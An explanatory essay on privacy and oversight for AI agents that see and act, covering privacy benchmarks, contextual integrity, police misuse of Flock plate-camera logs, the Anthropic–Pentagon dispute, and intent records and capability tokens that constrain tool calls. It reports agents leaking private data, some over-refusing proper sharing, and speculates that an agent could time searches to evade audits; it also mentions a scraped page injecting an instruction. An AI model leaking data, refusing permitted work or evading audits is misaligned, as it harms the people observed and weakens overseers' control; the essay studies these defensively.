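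The study used simulated indoor scenes, and in the second and third tiers the models chose from a short list of actions. An agent with a real camera has to think of the harmless action itself. Developers have also released stronger models since then.

### What tests in plain text miss

Some of the same researchers had already built EAPrivacy, a benchmark that describes rooms in structured text, listing the objects and their locations. Shen, Li and Li (2025) tested 16 models on it in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the most appropriate of three actions in 59 per cent of cases when the setting changed. When a task conflicted with a hint that something was private, the models' plans disturbed or revealed the private object in 71 to 98 per cent of trials.

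The same generation of models did far better on an older test that used only ordinary text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 leaked no secrets in its hardest part, where GPT-4 had leaked a secret in 39 per cent of summaries. But when GPT-5 wrote its own plan for a described room, it violated privacy in more than three-quarters of trials. It could identify the better action, since at high reasoning effort it chose correctly every time Shen and colleagues offered it three options.

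Part of this gap comes from difficulty with physical scenes rather than disregard for privacy. Given a plain list of ten objects, six versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 picked out the private one 92 per cent of the time on average. When the same kind of list was part of a structured scene, they did so 71 per cent of the time. With 30 objects, the figures were 91 and 57 per cent.

When a task involves real photographs, models also fail to act on norms they can state. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,026 pairs of cases much like the nurse and the insurer, each with one proper and one improper use of the same picture. For example, a photograph of someone in traditional dress at a festival might go to a cultural archivist or to an employer who is screening applicants. GPT-5 judged correctly whether sharing was appropriate about 90 per cent of the time, but when it had to complete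 the task, it shared the picture in 57 per cent of the improper cases. GPT-4o did so in 90 per cent.

When Wang and Zhang told two models to check each flow of information against privacy norms before acting, improper sharing fell from 82 to 30 per cent for Mistral Large 3 and from 80 to 13 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, while proper sharing stayed at 90 per cent or above. A general instruction to reason before sharing worked less well. Under that instruction, Mistral refused to share most pictures, whether or not sharing them was proper, and Qwen still shared 69 per cent of the pictures it should have withheld.

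More recent agents still disclose a lot. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in a benchmark called AgentCIScope. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, disclosed something improper in 32.5 per cent of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4 per cent. These rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information. On average, the agents leaked 17 per cent of protected credit-card details, but 77 per cent of booking details and 85 per cent of personal preferences. Such an agent might protect a claimant's card number but reveal, through a booking, when her house will be empty.

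Both benchmarks measure what agents share, so they test only part of what a sensing agent needs to do. The home-care agent must also decide whether to look into the bedroom at all.

### Having to look in order to know not to

An agent can't fully apply a norm until it knows what type of information a view contains, and it often has to look to find out. Nissenbaum describes a related problem with raw signals, such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates. They seem meaningless by themselves, so privacy norms don't cover them until someone interprets them.

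The problem appears in a second version of ImmersedPrivacy's first tier, in which a model can ask for closer views before it answers. The first pictures are from about 60 centimetres away, where small text is usually unreadable, the next from about 50, and the last from about 30, where the text is generally legible. Under the instructions, asking for a closer view was "always safe and never penalized". With these views, most models found the private object about 80 per cent of the time, however cluttered the scene, though several also flagged more harmless objects as the clutter increased.

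A model could therefore get full marks by reading a medical record and then correctly reporting that it was private. This was a reasonable way to test recognition, but a home robot that did the same would already have intruded. The students recognised the objects from the distant pictures alone, so better perception would make some close looks unnecessary, though it wouldn't help with a folded letter that could be a bill or a diagnosis.

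Some decisions don't require a look. Write a flow as (s, r, u, a, c), for the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and condition. Before looking, the agent usually knows s, r and c. Let A be the set of types that the view might contain, and suppose the agent also knows the subject u. Then:

- if the flow is proper for every a in A, the agent may look;
- if it is improper for every a in A, the agent should not look;
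- if it is proper for some a and improper for others, the agent has to look, ask or give up.

An insurer that wants to watch a patient's bedroom without the patient's consent should get nothing from the camera, whatever it shows. A robot searching a desk for a repair bill has a harder problem, because it cannot tell whether the next sheet is the bill or a love letter until it looks.

One reply is that the robot can take a first look at low detail. Suppose 20 of 100 sheets are private. Reading an ordinary sheet adds 1 unit of value to the task, and reading a private one does 10 units of harm, so reading everything gives 80 − 200 = −120. If the robot first looks from too far away to read the text, it might set aside 90 per cent of the private sheets and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. It then reads 72 ordinary sheets and 2 private ones, which gives 72 − 20 = 52.

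The benefit depends on how well the robot recognises private things from a distance. In simulated scenes with 15 objects, Gemini 3 Flash identified 64 per cent of the private objects without step-by-step reasoning or close-ups. At that rate, and with the same share of false alarms, the robot would read about 7 private sheets, and the harm would cancel the benefit. A low-detail look also does not protect private facts that are visible from far away, such as the presence of a second person in the bedroom. A masking program on the camera could take the first look instead, but it would have to recognise private things just as reliably.

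The agent could also ask permission. Wang and colleagues counted knocking at an empty office as needless caution, but an unnecessary knock does much less harm than walking in on a private conversation. Asking works less well when nobody suitable can answer, for example because the patient is asleep. The question can also reveal the secret, as when a robot tells the children about the pill bottles by asking them whether it may move them.

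### Whether to rely on the agent's judgement

The best argument for relying on judgement is that fixed rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. In one EAPrivacy scenario, a robot hears a cry for help from the flat next door and sees erratic silhouettes behind the window. If it followed a rule against observing neighbours, it would ignore both, when it should alert the authorities. When given two actions to choose from, the main models chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of such emergencies, and GPT-5 did so every time. However, the researchers had picked cases with clear answers, whereas in practice shouting next door could also come from a television.

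Contextual integrity also allows norms to change. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, then compares them with a new practice by how each affects people's interests, wider ethical and political values, and the aims of the setting. This comparison can justify overriding a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor tells public health officials about an infectious disease.

Critics object to this flexibility. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that the theory would erode privacy if courts adopted it. Judges would have to weigh values such as freedom, security and efficiency without a ranking, and choose between rival descriptions of the setting. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, but Google could call its users consumers of its services. Diamantis expects companies to win more of these disputes over time because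 they have more money and persistence than individuals. A practice that survives a challenge can then become an established norm. Nissenbaum acknowledges that established norms may simply favour the powerful, but hopes that her method of evaluation will expose this.

Diamantis is writing about judges, and he doesn't claim that other theories of privacy would do better. His objection applies more strongly to agents, because the operator chooses the agent and writes its instructions. The insurer could describe the bedroom recording to its agent as part of a business relationship with its customer, without mentioning healthcare, whereas a judge would also hear the patient's side.

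Norms also differ between cultures, and the tests reveal little about how agents handle this. The same five people, all familiar with American norms, rated how appropriate actions were in both physical benchmarks, so a score of 65 per cent partly measures agreement with those five. The raters disagreed about some actions, while the models' ratings were much more uniform. An agent could therefore seem sure of an answer on which reasonable people differ.

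On this evidence, letting an agent use its judgement to narrow the fixed limits is safer than letting it widen them. The home-care company could allow only the nurse to see the bedroom, and the agent could still withhold the view when a visitor arrives. If the agent failed to withhold it, the patient would have as much privacy as under the fixed limit alone. Withholding the view by mistake could be dangerous if the patient had fallen, so the agent should be able to alert a person who can restore it.

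The agent's judgement also depends on its information about the recipient and the condition, which usually comes from the operator. If an insurance investigator logs in as a nurse, the agent could apply the right norm and still send the picture to the wrong person.

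## Checking the operator's stated reasons

A check that catches one kind of lie from an operator can miss others. An insurance investigator might lie about who he is by logging in as a nurse. He might also log in under his own name but claim an authority he doesn't have, or have the authority but lie about why he wants the picture.

### Identity, authority and reason

Each kind of lie calls for different evidence.

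| Question | Evidence before the search | Evidence afterwards | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the operator? | A password, a code sent to a phone, the employer's staff register | Login times compared with working hours | Someone lends a login |
| Are they authorised? | Their role, a contract, the local law, a warrant | The search compared with those rules | The rules are vague, or the system can't apply them |
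| Is the reason true? | A crime report, emergency call or insurance claim made by someone else | The case file, and what the operator did with the result | A plausible lie |

The reason is the hardest to check because it depends on what the operator intends. A checker can only look for facts that are more likely if the reason is true than if it is false. The strength of such a fact, E, is the ratio

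P(E | true) / P(E | false).

The new odds that the reason is true are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the insurer tells a satellite provider that it wants to assess a roof for storm damage. An honest insurer and one looking for trampolines would both write this, so the ratio is 1 and the provider has learned nothing about whether the reason is true.

The provider could instead ask for the policyholder's claim. An honest insurer can always produce one, while an insurer looking for trampolines might have one for only a tenth of the addresses that interest it. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so odds of 4 to 1 that the insurer is honest become 40 to 1. The claim is good evidence because it comes from the policyholder rather than the insurer, but it doesn't show that the insurer will look only at the roof.

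### The logs of Flock's cameras

Police in the United States have probably carried out the largest test of stated reasons. Flock Safety has installed more than 120,000 cameras in the country since 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The cameras record every passing car's number plate and appearance, with the time and place. About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the system, and many let agencies in other states search their data. An officer doesn't need a warrant to search but has to give a reason, which the system stores in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered.

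Flock could tell which account had made a search, but not always who was using it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that federal immigration authorities obtained data through local police who ran searches for them or lent them logins. In August 2026 Flock made all users prove their identity in a second way besides a password, as its chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026). This makes logins harder to lend, but it doesn't stop an officer from running a search for a federal agent, because it checks the officer's identity and not his authority to make the search.

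Flock also had to show its own customers whose authority was behind a search. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock Safety promised to keep federal users out of statewide and nationwide searches and to label federal agencies clearly. A city can't reliably refuse federal requests unless it can recognise them.

Even when an operator's identity and authority are clear, their reason for a search may not be. *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against number plate cameras, describes a detective who lost his job after searching for his wife's number plate seven times. His lawyer said there had been a medical emergency. The search system could not check this, though an emergency call or a hospital record from that day might have settled it.

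### What officers wrote in the box

For years, officers could type anything as the reason for a search. EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. In about 20 per cent of these searches, or roughly 2.4 million, officers entered vague reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query".

More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Some may have had a good purpose. Police in Wichita, Kansas, for instance, ran 22 after a tip that someone planned to harm protesters. Police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. Their stated reason mentioned a protest and the abbreviation "ATL", which could mean Atlanta but is more probably police shorthand for "attempt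 to locate".

Other officers gave reasons that were specific and apparently true, but had little to do with serious crime. In a later analysis, EFF found that school district police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up more than half of the department's searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks nationwide. The district defended them as a way to detect residency fraud. EFF also found 26 agencies that had searched because of noise complaints, including loud exhausts and house parties, and several that gave job applications as the reason.

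Checking whether these reasons were true would not have stopped the searches, because Buford's police really were investigating where families lived. Someone with authority over the police has to decide whether that purpose justifies collecting records of a family's journeys, which can reveal visits to a doctor or a place of worship. The logs at least gave the public a chance to raise that question.

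An honest officer can also write a misleading reason. One police department told EFF that "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words for a search about a possible breach of a protective order, which had come to light during a background check.

A search can retrieve more data than its reason justifies, even when the reason is good. In *Disproportionate by Default*, van Pelt analysed another large collection of the logs and found that the average search with a recorded period covered about 18 days of movements. The sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, retrieved at least seven days in more than half of its welfare checks, though an officer who fears for someone's safety needs to know only where the car is now and perhaps where it was yesterday.

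### The filter on search terms

Reporters at 404 Media used the logs to uncover searches that broke state laws. Their article *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* describes local police searching on behalf of immigration authorities, and a Texas officer searching nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Illinois prohibits out-of-state police from using its data for either purpose. Flock had asked agencies to affirm that they would comply with Illinois law, but some did so and then entered prohibited reasons. In a June statement, Flock Safety (2025) said it had cut off 47 agencies from Illinois data since May.

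On 12 June 2025 Flock added a filter that left Illinois cameras out of a search if the stated reason contained a term that suggested a prohibited purpose. Officers soon found that they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had agreed with Flock on similar filters for his state, but by October he had concluded that they were easy to get around.

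The filter could stop an officer who didn't know the law or who named a prohibited purpose by habit, but not anyone who knew which words to avoid. In text messages quoted by the ACLU, an officer complained that he had lost access to Flock after someone apparently used a colleague's account and entered "immigration" as the reason. He seems to have concluded that the word attracted attention.

EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped or offensive terms for Romani people in their stated reasons for searches, often without mentioning a crime. EFF contacted a sample of these agencies. In California, Sacramento police said they had reminded staff to be careful about how they documented reasons, and a representative in Irvine suggested using a case number or a different term. Changing the wording would remove the insult, but it would also make discriminatory searches harder to find.

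EFF saw no sign that any department whose cameras were included in these searches had objected to them. The departments may never have read the stated reasons. Outside agencies commonly search a single city's system hundreds of thousands of times a month, and one person spending ten seconds on each reason would need about 556 hours to read 200,000 of them.

The abortion search shows how much a short reason can leave out. The officer had written "had an abortion, search for female". Flock, relying on the sheriff, said the woman's family feared she was hurt and that police were looking for a missing person. According to sheriff's office records made public in October 2025, deputies had also opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging her. Deputies may have been both worried about her and investigating her. If the officer had written only "missing person",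 the filter would have let the search through and reporters would probably never have noticed it.

### The menu of offences

In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose at least one type of offence from a menu. Thomas (2025) explained in *Offense Type Dropdown* that the categories came mainly from the national system for crime statistics and would make records clearer and more consistent. Officers who chose "Other" also had to type a reason. Flock also told Californian agencies that the menu would help prevent prohibited uses. Van Pelt dates the change to January 2026, so it may have reached some users later.

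A menu of reasons prevents spelling mistakes and meaningless entries, and it makes searches easier to count. But it also gives a dishonest officer a list of acceptable answers. Many officers chose "other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches*, which reports on a later EFF analysis. Officers were still entering reasons such as "LMAO" and "idk" in 2026. The title of Collins (2026), *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'*, comes from another officer's stated reason.

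The menu may have made the logs less informative, because an officer who would once have typed "protest" can now select a traffic offence, and a reader of the log would see nothing unusual. Flock has not published a comparison of how often officers searched improperly before and after the change, so it's unclear whether the menu prevented any misuse.

### Case codes and automated audits

Since July 2025 Flock has let police departments that use its number-plate readers require a case number for every search. In early August 2026 the Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing number-plate readers. About a week later, on 13 August, Flock said it would make case numbers compulsory by the end of the year. Officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system. In an emergency they may search without one, but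 the system will flag the search for review.

This is meant to connect each search to an investigation that exists outside Flock. How well it works will depend on what the software checks. If it checks only that the box contains a number, an officer can invent one. If it checks that the case exists, he can use a colleague's case number. If it also checks that the number plate appears in the case file, he has to falsify the file, which is more work and leaves better evidence against him. Langley describes early results from the optional version as promising but gives no figures, and he doesn't explain how thoroughly the software will verify the codes.

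The ACLU objects that officers can enter false case numbers or claim to have mistyped them. Civil rights lawyers told the ACLU that some officers already do this with body camera footage they want to lose. Case numbers also shift the power to check officers' reasons from the public to the police. A reporter can understand "immigration" in a log, but can't learn anything from a case number without obtaining the file.

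The other compulsory measure is Audit Assistance, a program that looks for unusual searches, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity at night, and reports them to an administrator. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, gives the example of an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. Flock introduced the program in April 2026, and about a third of its customers had adopted it by August. Flock also plans to suspend users automatically when their searches look abnormal, until an administrator has reviewed them.

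Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, including four officers, after Flock's audit function alerted it to misuse. The department accused them of looking up friends and relatives or letting an outside officer use the city's cameras.

An audit's effectiveness also depends on who receives the report. In some towns, the Flock administrator is the police chief. Prosecutors in Georgia charged one chief with stalking after he searched for his former girlfriend's number plate hundreds of times. A report to the chief would be useless in such a case, so somebody outside the department needs to receive it too.

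### How much misuse the audits catch

Langley argues that the scandals show the system working. "Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Washington Post, adding that he wanted to find all of them. Flock says its technology helps police with more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it helped detect over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. It also says the cities own the data and decide who can use it.

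He is partly right about the logs. Without them, several of these officers would probably have kept their jobs. But the number caught doesn't show how many escaped, and the ACLU points out that Flock could be catching 95 per cent of offenders or 5 per cent. With 50 known offenders, the total would be about 53 at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), compiled for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes warrantless use of the cameras, lists more than 100 incidents. That list also contains only what somebody discovered, and it includes wrongful stops and other errors as well as stalking.

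Flock made a similar mistake when it interpreted its own logs. After the abortion controversy, it said an audit of all searches had found no credible case of police looking for vulnerable women seeking healthcare. As the ACLU replied, the audit showed only that no officer had written down such a purpose in a form Flock recognised and believed.

An independent evaluator could estimate the true rate of improper searches by choosing searches at random and investigating each one, whether or not the software had flagged it. If 10 out of 1,000 searches had no legitimate purpose, the estimated rate would be 1 per cent, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, or roughly 60,000 to 220,000 of 12 million searches. The evaluator could then check how many of the 10 the software had flagged, but would need a much larger sample to estimate reliably how often the software catches improper searches.

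Flock keeps its criteria for abnormal behaviour secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them. This is a reasonable precaution, but an evaluator could still test the program in confidence. Until someone does, the deterrence formula for spot audits lacks a reliable estimate of the chance of getting caught.

### When an agent writes the reason

The people in these logs often revealed misuse through carelessness, which is less likely with an AI agent. Suppose officers give vague reasons for 50 per cent of improper searches and 15 per cent of proper ones. A vague reason then multiplies the odds that a search was proper by 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, a reduction of 70 per cent. An agent can write a specific reason for every search with no extra effort. If it does this equally well for proper and improper searches, the factor becomes 1 and the wording no longer helps an auditor tell them apart.

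This can happen even when the agent is honest. If an officer falsely tells it that his wife's car is stolen, it will choose "stolen vehicle" from the menu and write a sensible explanation. An agent with access to the records system could also find an open case that seems to fit. In the tests of office agents, merely asking the agents to justify their tool calls slightly increased the personal information they retrieved, which gives some reason for concern.

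Automated audits would also need new criteria. A burst of searches at three in the morning is suspicious for an officer but normal for software. An agent trying to avoid detection could spread its searches over the day. An agent that was only being thorough might search for the same plate under several case numbers because the car appeared in several cases.

Agents make it easier to demand better evidence for an operator's stated reasons. Busy officers may resent having to attach a report to every search, but an agent can do it in a moment. The camera system could refuse a search unless the license plate appeared in a crime report that another person had already filed. A signed token could prove that the records system had issued the case number. An auditor could also compare the agent's searches with those a good investigation plan would include. An officer could still file a false report,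 but he would have to involve someone else or create a second record that an investigator could disprove.

The Flock logs are therefore a reason to keep recording what agents claim, without treating the claims as verification. EFF and 404 Media found the protest searches, residency checks and immigration searches because the people searching had to record a reason. The ACLU similarly argues that logging should be standard practice but is not a sufficient check on police power.

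### A purpose that the supplier forbids

Better evidence about reasons doesn't help when an operator openly wants something lawful and the supplier refuses to provide it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had such a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the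 department had it.

Flock had a record of every search but mostly left its customers to decide what was proper. Anthropic limited the purposes it allowed but, unlike Flock, had no record it could use to check compliance.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Congress had created that label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems.

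### The court rulings so far

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. It also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, and that the designation exceeded the law it was based on.

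The court doubted that officials had feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had suggested using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. On 4 March, after he had signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating with Anthropic, writing that "we are very close here". The government had also retreated from its claim that the company could reach deployed models through a back door.

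The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges who later formed the majority emphasised at the hearing in May how unpredictable AI models are. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing and later dissented.

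On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November.

Neither court decided who should set limits on surveillance. The California court accepted that the department may choose another supplier, but objected to how it had punished this one. The appeals court considered whether the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. A supplier can still refuse to sell for a purpose it opposes, but while the September ruling stands, it may lose much more than one contract by refusing.

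### Who should set the limit

The department's main argument is that voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws that govern surveillance, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He was also concerned that a commander needs to know a tool will work in an emergency. One of his under secretaries said Anthropic had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.

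Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over its lawful military uses. This would be a serious objection if the supplier approved individual operations. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its two restrictions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

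Anthropic's reliability argument rests on its knowledge of how its models fail. It warned that using Claude for domestic mass surveillance could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", a form of overreach. The experiments with office agents support this concern in general, though they did not test Claude in military systems. A supplier is well placed to set such a limit, but the justification would weaken if its models became more reliable.

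Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A law that lets an analyst read any public post may have seemed harmless when an analyst could read only a few hundred a day, but an agent could read everyone's posts and combine them into profiles. Limiting an operator to lawful uses also restricts it very little where the law exempts that operator. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that the United Kingdom exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules that govern AI.

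This is a strong argument for changing the law, but a weaker one for letting a company decide permanently what the law should be. Another company might use the same freedom to forbid investigations of its own industry. A supplier's ban is easier to defend as a temporary measure when it is narrow, public and known to the customer before it buys. Anthropic's two restrictions largely met those conditions.

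In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Langley wrote that elected officials and communities, not a private technology company, should determine how police use the system. A year later he made the optional safeguards compulsory, saying he had expected local lawmakers to require them and they hadn't. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project at New York University welcomed the change but called it "completely backward" to rely on one company for protections that the law should require everywhere.

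A ban by one supplier, like a geofence at one satellite company, also has the weakness that the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If one of them agrees to all lawful uses, Americans are no better protected from surveillance, although they may learn from the dispute that the government wanted to be able to conduct it.

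Any limit, in a contract or a law, would also need to define mass surveillance. Tempe's police made only three searches for a red vehicle, possibly to find a single suspect, yet these could have returned every red car that passed the cameras during the period. A rule might require a warrant when an agent examines the records of more than a certain number of people, with a series of related searches counted as one. Anthropic can't do this counting because it has no access to the department's logs. An inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the government, could read classified logs and report breaches to Congress without giving a company any part in military decisions.

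## Turning a stated task into enforceable permissions

Anthropic couldn't test the Department of Defense's requests against its contract. An intent record, which is a stored, machine-checkable statement of what a request permits, makes such a test possible. Software checks each tool call against the record before allowing the call.

Someone first has to turn an instruction such as "Check our 40 roofs for storm damage" into a recorded set of limits that a program can apply. A customer who clicks a button marked "buy" gives a program an unambiguous instruction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that people instruct agents through loose text, documents, images and recordings, which contain no such machine-readable sign of consent.

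### From a request to a record

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) distinguish three kinds of intent. The expressed intent is the request as the operator wrote it. The inferred intent is how the system interprets that request, using fixed rules, a language model or both. The authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow. The system stores the authorised intent, with its limits and an expiry time, in an "intent certificate".

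Suppose a claims manager at the insurer asks for the roof check, and a model reads this as a request to search for old pictures, order new ones and count damaged cars. The insurer's account doesn't allow vehicle detection, so the system drops the cars and records the rest. It follows one rule:

permissions under the record ⪯ existing permissions,

where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The record may narrow what the account allows and never widen it, so a mistaken or manipulated model can't give the agent any power that the account lacks.

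The rule allows the record to be broader than the request. If the account covers the whole country, the model can write down "the town" instead of the 40 roofs without breaking the rule, which exposes thousands of households. Zhu and Wang prove that their system never exceeds existing permissions. Their proof that it also stays within the request assumes that the record is faithful and that the system correctly predicts what each tool call will do.

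Only the operator's message can create a record. If a scraped page contains the words "also photograph the house next door", the agent may read them, but they don't give it permission to take the photograph. Zhu and Wang also recommend separate records for the stages of a longer job. The insurer could start with a record for satellite pictures and issue another for drone flights after an employee has picked out the doubtful roofs.

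A gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, applies the record. It hides tools that the record rules out, then checks whether the record permits each call's type of action, resources and amounts. It can refuse the call, ask for clarification, save a draft, calculate the effects in advance, ask for confirmation or carry out the call. It never carries out a call immediately if the action is risky or the meaning of the request is unclear.

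### The five parts of a Bounded Agents record

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, specifies a record with five parts, the last of them optional. If the storm struck on 3 October 2026, the insurer's might look like this:

| Part | Storm assessment |
|---|---|
| Objective | Assess storm damage to 40 insured roofs |
| Resource patterns | Pictures of the 40 roof polygons from two named satellite providers and the insurer's drone; weather records; property listings for the 40 addresses |
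| Action types | Search archive, order picture, fly drone, read page |
| Prohibitions | Social networks; results of person or vehicle detection; drone pictures with unmasked people |
| Action-resource map | Archive searches: the year before the storm. New pictures and flights: 3 October to 2 November. Satellite pixels: 50 centimetres or larger |

The gateway applies the prohibitions first, and they override everything else. It then uses the map for any action the map covers and the broader patterns for the rest. Muruaga gives no matching rule for the objective, so the gateway enforces the patterns and ignores the sentence about storm damage.

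The patterns match names, so "roof/*" would match "roof/17". Muruaga leaves detailed checks of a call's contents to other software. The insurer would therefore need a geofence program to check whether coordinates lie inside roof 17 before the gateway could apply the record.

Muruaga's refinement proposition states the narrowing rule exactly. Let R be the permitted resources and A the permitted action types, with Ψ marking the record and S the agent's existing scope. If

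R_Ψ ⊆ R_S and A_Ψ ⊆ A_S,

then the existing scope permits every action that the record permits. The proof is short. A permitted action uses a resource in R_Ψ, which is also in R_S, and its type is in A_Ψ, which is also in A_S. The system checks both conditions when it creates the record.

The one exception is that a record can widen which actions the agent may combine, because the proposition covers only resources and action types. An organisation can ban combinations of actions within a session, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. A record that explicitly authorises both actions lifts the ban on that pair. Muruaga limits the risk by fixing these exemptions before the session starts, so the agent can't add any, and by allowing no exemptions from bans on longer sequences.

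The operator chooses one of three enforcement levels, and the agent can't change that choice. Under "strict", the gateway refuses a call that falls outside the record. Under "warn", it allows the call and logs it in more detail, and under "audit", it allows the call and flags it. Muruaga suggests starting with the weaker levels and moving to stricter ones as the records improve. This makes sense for finding out how often a record would block legitimate work, but it doesn't protect the neighbours during the trial, because the gateway still lets the agent observe them.

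### Signed capability tokens

A record on the insurer's gateway is of little use to another company that receives a request from one of the insurer's agents. Sending a capability token with the request solves this. The token is a signed file that grants a named agent a specific permission for a short time.

In AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a token specifies the agent, action, resource, session, declared intent, expiry time and number of calls allowed. It also lists the permissions the agent must already hold and those it may not combine with this one. A digital signature covers all these fields, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a change. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer.

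Before issuing a token, AgentCap checks that it hasn't suspended the agent, that the tool is in its catalogue and that the declared intent is on the tool's permitted list. It also checks the agent's trust score, prerequisites and forbidden combinations. A trusted source must support sensitive details such as a payment's recipient, and a document the agent happened to read doesn't count. When the agent uses the token, the gateway checks its signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and that nobody has revoked it. The agent must be the one named in the token, and the call must match the token's action and resource.

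The model supplies the declared intent, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good behaviour. The signature proves that the system approved a call labelled "storm damage", but not that anyone wants the picture for that purpose. An insurer looking for trampolines would get an equally valid token with the same label.

The company that receives the token may know even less about the purpose. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) would let a token include a transaction's purpose, but they prefer that services not learn a user's full intentions. An airline, for example, can sell a seat without knowing why the passenger is travelling, which protects the passenger's privacy. But a satellite provider that saw only polygons, dates and a price would have no basis for questioning what the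 pictures were for.

### Passing authority to another agent

An agent can pass on part of its authority. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user gives a travel agent a budget of $5,000, and it gives a flight-booking agent a token for $1,500. AgentCap requires every such token to satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d,

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of times that agents may pass the authority on again. The primes mark the new token. Because d falls at every step, the chain has to end.

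An agent can't narrow the permissions in an ordinary signed token before passing it on, because nobody can alter the token after signing. *CAPMAS* (2026) explains that an agent that needs project files might therefore have to receive a token that also opens personnel records. The paper instead uses macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. For example, one agent can limit the token to project files, and the next can limit it to reading them.

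AgentCap's rule is less flexible because the action and resource have to stay the same. If the insurer defined all 40 roofs as one resource, its agent couldn't give a drone agent access to only the five doubtful ones. Bounded Agents would allow this because it keeps the resources that are in both agents' scopes.

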